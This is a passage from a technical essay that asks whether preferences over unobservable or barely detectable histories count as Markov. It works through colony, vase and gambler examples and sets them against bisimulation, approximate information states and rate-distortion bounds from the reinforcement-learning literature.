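A light may seem too trivial to test the verificationist reply. A commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* imagines a machine that tortures someone in a black box for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. If Marta's button switched this machine on and off, her table of histories and tests would be the same as it is with the light. The commenter regards the torture as very bad, even though nobody outside could ever detect it.

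Yudkowsky's own example is a spaceship that travels to a distant part of the universe and founds a colony. By the time it arrives, the universe will have expanded too much for the colonists ever to send a message back. He asks whether it would be worth launching the ship for the sake of the people who would live there.

We can turn this into a check for preferences. Suppose Amara packed two crates of seed for the colony. Only she knows which crate has good seed, and the colonists can't tell the crates apart. For a while, a message from her can still reach the ship, but no reply can ever reach her. She can tell the colonists to plant the left crate or the right one.

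| What she packed | Tell them to plant the left crate | Tell them to plant the right crate |
|---|---|---|
| good seed in the left crate | they eat | they starve |
| good seed in the right crate | they starve | they eat |

If packing the crates left no trace on Earth, both histories leave her in the same predictive state. She wants the colonists to eat, so her ranking reverses between them and her preference is history-dependent. If the ship were close enough to reply, the test "name the left crate and hear of a good harvest" would distinguish the histories and her preference would be Markov, even though the colonists' fate would be the same.

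*This Territory Does Not Exist* calls the spaceship "a tough question", because it is hard to say why we should benefit other people if the claim that they exist is meaningless. The author expects the view to support ordinary altruism in the end. The essay also argues that kindness to a neighbour raises the same problem, since we can't observe a neighbour's inner experiences. But we can observe whether a neighbour has eaten, and somebody could care about that without settling any question about inner experience. Amara can't do the same for the colonists, because she will never observe anything about them. In the comments, the author adds that verificationism shouldn't change any decision unless the decision depends on claims that are irrelevant to predictions. Amara's decision does depend on such claims.

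Philosophers of well-being discuss related cases, and some conclude that what we never learn about can't benefit us. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who meets a sick stranger on a train and hopes the stranger will recover. The stranger does, but the man never hears of it. Parfit found it implausible that the recovery makes the man's own life go better. The paper argues that a satisfied desire benefits us only while we are aware that it is satisfied, even if the desire is about our own life. Its example is an author under a repressive regime whose smuggled book succeeds abroad, but who never finds out.

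This view limits what can be good *for Amara*. If she never learns whether the colonists ate, a good harvest doesn't benefit her. But the paper assumes that the stranger recovers and that the man's desire is satisfied, and a verificationist can't easily make claims like these about the colonists. Amara isn't trying to benefit herself, so her choice of crate can still matter even if the paper is right.

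An agent's own death raises the same problem. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. Her theory could represent death by having the agent receive the same special observation forever afterwards. All deaths then lead to the same instrumental state and have the same reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer a death that saves the person to one that doesn't. Kosoy considers letting the robot go on observing the world as a powerless "ghost", but thinks this is too fragile to rely on. She also considers having many "dead" states that look identical but carry different rewards. The robot's sacrifice would then make sense, but her guarantees about learning would no longer hold, because the robot could not find out by experiment which of those states it would be in.

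## A repair that leaves a one-in-a-million trace

Marta's light and Eva's promise don't change the probability of any test. But most events leave some trace, and under the predictive definition even the slightest trace makes the state different.

Judith keeps a vase that belonged to her grandmother. Last year it either survived a house move or broke, and if it broke, a restorer replaced it with a copy. Judith remembers which happened. Each day she can tap the vase, which produces a high or a low note, or give it away for good. She gets a reward of 1 for each day she keeps the original, 0 for each day she keeps a copy, and ½ for each day without a vase, including the day she gives it away. She therefore keeps the original but gives away a copy.

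When Judith taps the original, the note is high with probability ½, whatever the earlier notes were. If the same is true of the copy, every test has the same probability after either history, so both histories lead to the same state. Her preference is then history-dependent, like the widow's preference for her own ring.

Now suppose that the copy's glaze is slightly thinner, and its note is high with probability 0.500001. The test "tap and hear a high note" separates the histories, so Judith's preference is Markov, even though she wants the same thing as before and can't hear the difference.

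To detect the difference by tapping, somebody would need an enormous number of taps. After $n$ taps, the copy should have produced $10^{-6}n$ more high notes than the original, while chance alone makes the count vary with a standard deviation of about $\tfrac12\sqrt n$. For an error rate of 5% in each direction, the gap has to be about 3.29 standard deviations:

$$10^{-6}\,n = 3.29 \cdot \tfrac12\sqrt n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 2.7 \times 10^{12}.$$

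That is 2.7 million million taps, or about 86,000 years at one tap per second.

The same difference in probability can be much easier to detect. If the original never produced a high note and the copy produced one once in a million taps, three million taps would be enough, which is about five weeks at the same rate. How hard it is to distinguish two histories therefore depends on how common the observation is as well as on the size of the difference.

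Researchers who use bisimulation to shrink models have the same problem. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) note in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* that an infinitesimal change in one transition probability can stop two states from being bisimilar. This leaves them with a larger model, whereas under the proposal it means that the label may depend on the glaze. If the copy's probability could be any number near ½, an exact match would be a coincidence, so almost every repair would make Judith's preference Markov.

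### Three vases and a tolerance of 0.05

One remedy is to ignore small differences in probability. Suppose the vase might also have been broken and glued back together, and that a tap produces a high note with probability 0.50 for the original, 0.54 for the mended vase and 0.58 for the copy. We let two histories share a state if the probability of every one-tap test differs by at most 0.05 between them.

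The original then matches the mended vase, and the mended vase matches the copy, but the original and the copy differ by 0.08. We can't put all three in one group. We can group the mended vase with either of the others, and both groupings have two groups and respect the tolerance. They give opposite verdicts on the following preferences:

| Preference | Original and mended vase share a state | Mended vase and copy share a state |
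|---|---|---|
| keep the vase unless it is a copy | Markov | history-dependent |
| keep the vase only if it never broke | history-dependent | Markov |
| win money by betting on a high note | history-dependent | Markov |

In the last row, a bet costs 52 cents and pays a dollar if the note is high. It loses 2 cents on average with the original vase and gains 2 cents with the mended one, so a gambler who wants only money passes on the first and bets on the second. With the tolerance, this real difference in her prospects can make her count as history-dependent.

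Exact equality avoids this because it carries over from one pair to the next. If two groupings both predict perfectly, we can merge any histories that share a group in either one, repeating until nothing more merges. Each merge joins histories with exactly the same predictions, so the merged grouping also predicts perfectly and is at least as coarse as both. The coarsest grouping is therefore unique. With a tolerance, each merge can add an error of 0.05, and the errors accumulate.

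Spork and colleagues construct a chain of states in which each state is within a tolerance of $1/n$ of the next, but the state at one end moves to a particular place with probability 0 and the state at the other end with probability 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, 21 states are enough. They also give an example like the three vases, in which two groupings respect the tolerance but there is no single largest one.

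If we drop the groups and keep only the relation "within the tolerance", uniqueness returns in the version that Spork and colleagues start from, because there is one largest relation of this kind. But a relation that doesn't sort histories into groups doesn't give us states. We could still call a preference Markov if it ranks plans the same way after any two histories within the tolerance. But every Markov preference would then rank plans the same way at both ends of the chain, so the preference of a gambler who bets only when the odds are good would not count as Markov.

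Another option is to search for the grouping with the fewest groups. The three vases show that this grouping may not be unique, and Abel notes that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large problems. In his experiments he merged states greedily, one after another, in random order because the order affected the result.

Abel's own solution is to divide the scale into intervals of fixed width, or *buckets*, and merge the states that fall into the same bucket. He does this with the values of actions, but we can do the same with predictions. Sharing a bucket is transitive, so we always get groups, and we can compute them quickly. But the groups depend on where we place the edges. With buckets 0.05 wide, the mended vase shares a bucket with the original if there is an edge at 0.545, and with the copy if there is an edge at 0.535. If an edge lies between 0.5 and 0.500001,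 the one-in-a-million difference again determines the label.

### What the established approximations guarantee

Researchers use approximate states because they are good enough for choosing actions, and have proved limits on how much reward an agent can lose by using them. To see what those limits mean for Judith, we can compare her with Ravi, who gets a reward of 1 for every high note and doesn't care which vase makes it. Suppose we merge the original with the copy whose chance of a high note is 0.500001, and use a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, so that nobody's total discounted reward can exceed 10.

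An *approximate bisimulation* relaxes the two conditions of an exact one. If states $s_1$ and $s_2$ share a group, then for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$|r(s_1,a) - r(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon_R, \qquad |P(G \mid s_1,a) - P(G \mid s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon_T.$$

The analyst chooses the tolerances $\varepsilon_R$ for rewards and $\varepsilon_T$ for transitions. Abel gives the following limit for rewards between 0 and 1, crediting Taïga and colleagues with tightening it:

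$$V^*(s) - V^{\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon_R + 2\gamma\,\varepsilon_T\,(N-1)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the most an agent can expect to earn from state $s$, $V^\phi(s)$ is what it can expect to earn by following the best policy for the grouped model, and $N$ is the number of groups. In our example the groups are "vase" and "no vase", and $\varepsilon_T$ is 0 because both vases move between the groups in the same way. For Ravi, $\varepsilon_R$ is one in a million. For Judith it is 1, because keeping the original earns her 1 and keeping the copy earns her nothing.

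A *bisimulation distance* measures how far apart two states are instead of grouping them. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, use the distance that satisfies

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \Big),$$

where $W_d$ pairs up the possible next states as favourably as it can and takes their average distance. They state that the most an agent can earn differs between $s$ and $s'$ by at most $d(s,s')/(1-\gamma)$. (With this definition, the difference is at most $d$ itself. The extra factor is needed when the reward difference is multiplied by $1-\gamma$.) The analyst chooses the discount, and the guarantee covers only the reward that appears in the formula.

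Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, describe distances under a fixed policy that can use *labels*, facts attached to each state, instead of rewards. If the label is the last note and the policy is to keep tapping, the distance between the original and the copy is about 9 in a million for everybody. Judith's reward isn't a function of the notes, so this distance doesn't limit how much she could lose.

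An *information state* is a summary of the history that is enough to compute the expected reward and to predict the summary's own next value. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent with such a summary can plan one step at a time. The approximate version, which *AURA* (2026) uses for robot memory, allows an error of $\varepsilon$ in the expected reward and $\delta$ in the prediction of the next summary. To measure the second error, the analyst chooses a class of functions and takes the largest difference between the true and predicted averages of any function in it. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) gives this limit on the error in an agent's estimate of what it can earn:

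$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma\,\delta\,\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\bar r$ is a bound on the size of the rewards. If the summary is just "vase", the best single reward estimate for Judith's tapping is ½, so $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$, $\delta = 0$ and the limit is 5. She can earn 10 with the original, but the summary gives an estimate of 5, so the error is as large as the formula allows.

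*MaxIM* (2026) starts instead from the information that a summary loses. If $D$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one prediction differs from another, the error in one step is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Unlike a tolerance on probabilities, the divergence reflects how hard a difference is to detect. It is about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ between chances of 0.5 and 0.500001, but about $10^{-6}$ between one in a million and zero. The bound assumes that rewards and observations depend on the history only through a target that the analyst names. If the assumption holds only roughly, an extra error remains however much information the summary keeps. Judith's reward meets the assumption only if the target includes whether the vase broke.

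Finally, methods based on *rate-distortion theory*, the mathematics of lossy compression, trade the size of a description against its errors. Rosas compresses both states and actions. If we compress only states, his method minimises

$$I(\bar S; S) + \beta \cdot (\text{average distortion}),$$

where $I(\bar S;S)$ is the number of bits that the compressed state $\bar S$ keeps about the full state $S$. The distortion is a distance like the one above, built from a particular reward. The analyst chooses $\beta$, the price of distortion in bits, and also how heavily to weight each situation in the average. If we compress actions too, another parameter sets the price of information about them.

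Rosas proves that an agent's estimate of the reward it can get is wrong by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of two errors, one from imperfect learning within the compressed problem and one from the compression itself. He therefore recommends starting with a coarse description and refining it once the learning error falls below the compression error. This suits a learning agent, but a definition of the state can't depend on how much the agent has learned.

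If the original and the copy are equally common, it takes one bit to record which vase Judith has. With ordinary groups, recording it is worth the cost when $\beta$ exceeds 2 divided by the distance between the vases. (Rosas also allows soft groups, which a state belongs to with some probability, so there may be no sharp line between merging and separating.) The methods give these numbers for the same pair of vases:

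| | Ravi | Judith |
|---|---|---|
| limit on the loss from merging the vases | 0.0002 | 200 |
| bisimulation distance between the vases | 0.00001 | 10 |
| limit on the error with the summary "vase" | 0.000005 | 5 |
| $\beta$ above which separating the vases is worthwhile | 200,000 | 0.2 |

Ravi can safely ignore the difference. For Judith, the limit of 200 is useless because she can't earn more than 10. She actually loses 5 by ignoring which vase she has, because she must then sometimes keep a copy or give away the original.

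This doesn't help us classify Judith's preference. If we build the approximation from her own reward, the vases are far apart and her preference is Markov, just as every preference is Markov on the exact bisimulation built from it. If we build it from the notes or from Ravi's reward, the vases merge and her preference is history-dependent. The guarantees cover rewards that nearly agree within each group, and Judith's reward doesn't when the vases are grouped together.

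States within a small tolerance of each other can also behave very differently in the distant future. Spork and colleagues cite a result that if two states are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the probability of any set of outcomes over the next $k$ steps differs between them by at most $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, this bound is about 0.63 after a million steps. The same paper also describes three states that are all within the tolerance of each other, although one is certain to reach a goal, one never reaches it, and the third reaches it half the time. This can happen however small the tolerance is, because an event with a tiny, fixed chance at every step will almost certainly happen eventually.

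### A score in place of the label

We could measure how much a preference's rankings vary between histories that predict almost the same future, instead of asking whether the preference is Markov. We would need to know how much each reversal matters as well as how many there are, because the gambler's ranking reverses wherever a bet changes from slightly bad to slightly good.

Suppose the utilities of all the outcomes in play lie between 0 and 1. Let $D(h,h')$ be the largest difference in the probability of any event in the next $n$ steps, under any plan. Let $L(h,h')$ be what the agent loses if, after $h'$, it follows the plan that is best after $h$. If the agent cares only about what it observes from now on, the value of each plan differs between the two histories by at most $D$, so

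$$L(h,h') \le 2D(h,h').$$

Any loss above this must come from something other than the agent's prospects. We can therefore score the pair by $L - 2D$, or 0 if that is negative, and score a preference by its highest-scoring pair of histories. The gambler scores 0 on every pair. Judith loses ½ if she treats one vase as the other, so if she looks one day ahead, her scores are:

| Copy's chance of a high note | Exact label | Judith's score |
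|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | history-dependent | 0.5 |
| 0.500001 | Markov | 0.499998 |
| 0.58 | Markov | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | Markov | 0 |

Her score falls gradually as the copy becomes easier to recognise, and a difference of one part in a million hardly changes it. Similarly, the one-step-ahead score is almost the same whether Vera's lucky count of six is a separate state or is merged with a count of five.

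I think the score describes these preferences better than the exact label. It still compares what an agent wants with what it can expect, and the probabilities in $D$ don't depend on its wishes. But the analyst has to choose how many steps to look ahead. Over a trillion taps, the one-in-a-million difference gives a $D$ of about 0.68, and Judith's score falls to 0. The analyst also has to choose a scale for utility. If one of her plans could win her a vase that she valued ten times as much as the original, fitting everything between 0 and 1 would shrink the loss of ½ to 0.05. It would also be reasonable to average over pairs of histories instead of taking the highest score, but the analyst would then have to decide how much weight to give each pair.

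These choices change the score, but the proposal was supposed to leave the analyst nothing to choose. The score also doesn't define a state, which a Markov reward and Wentworth's theorem both need. If every path leaves some faint trace, no two paths lead to the same state, even when the score is 0.499998.
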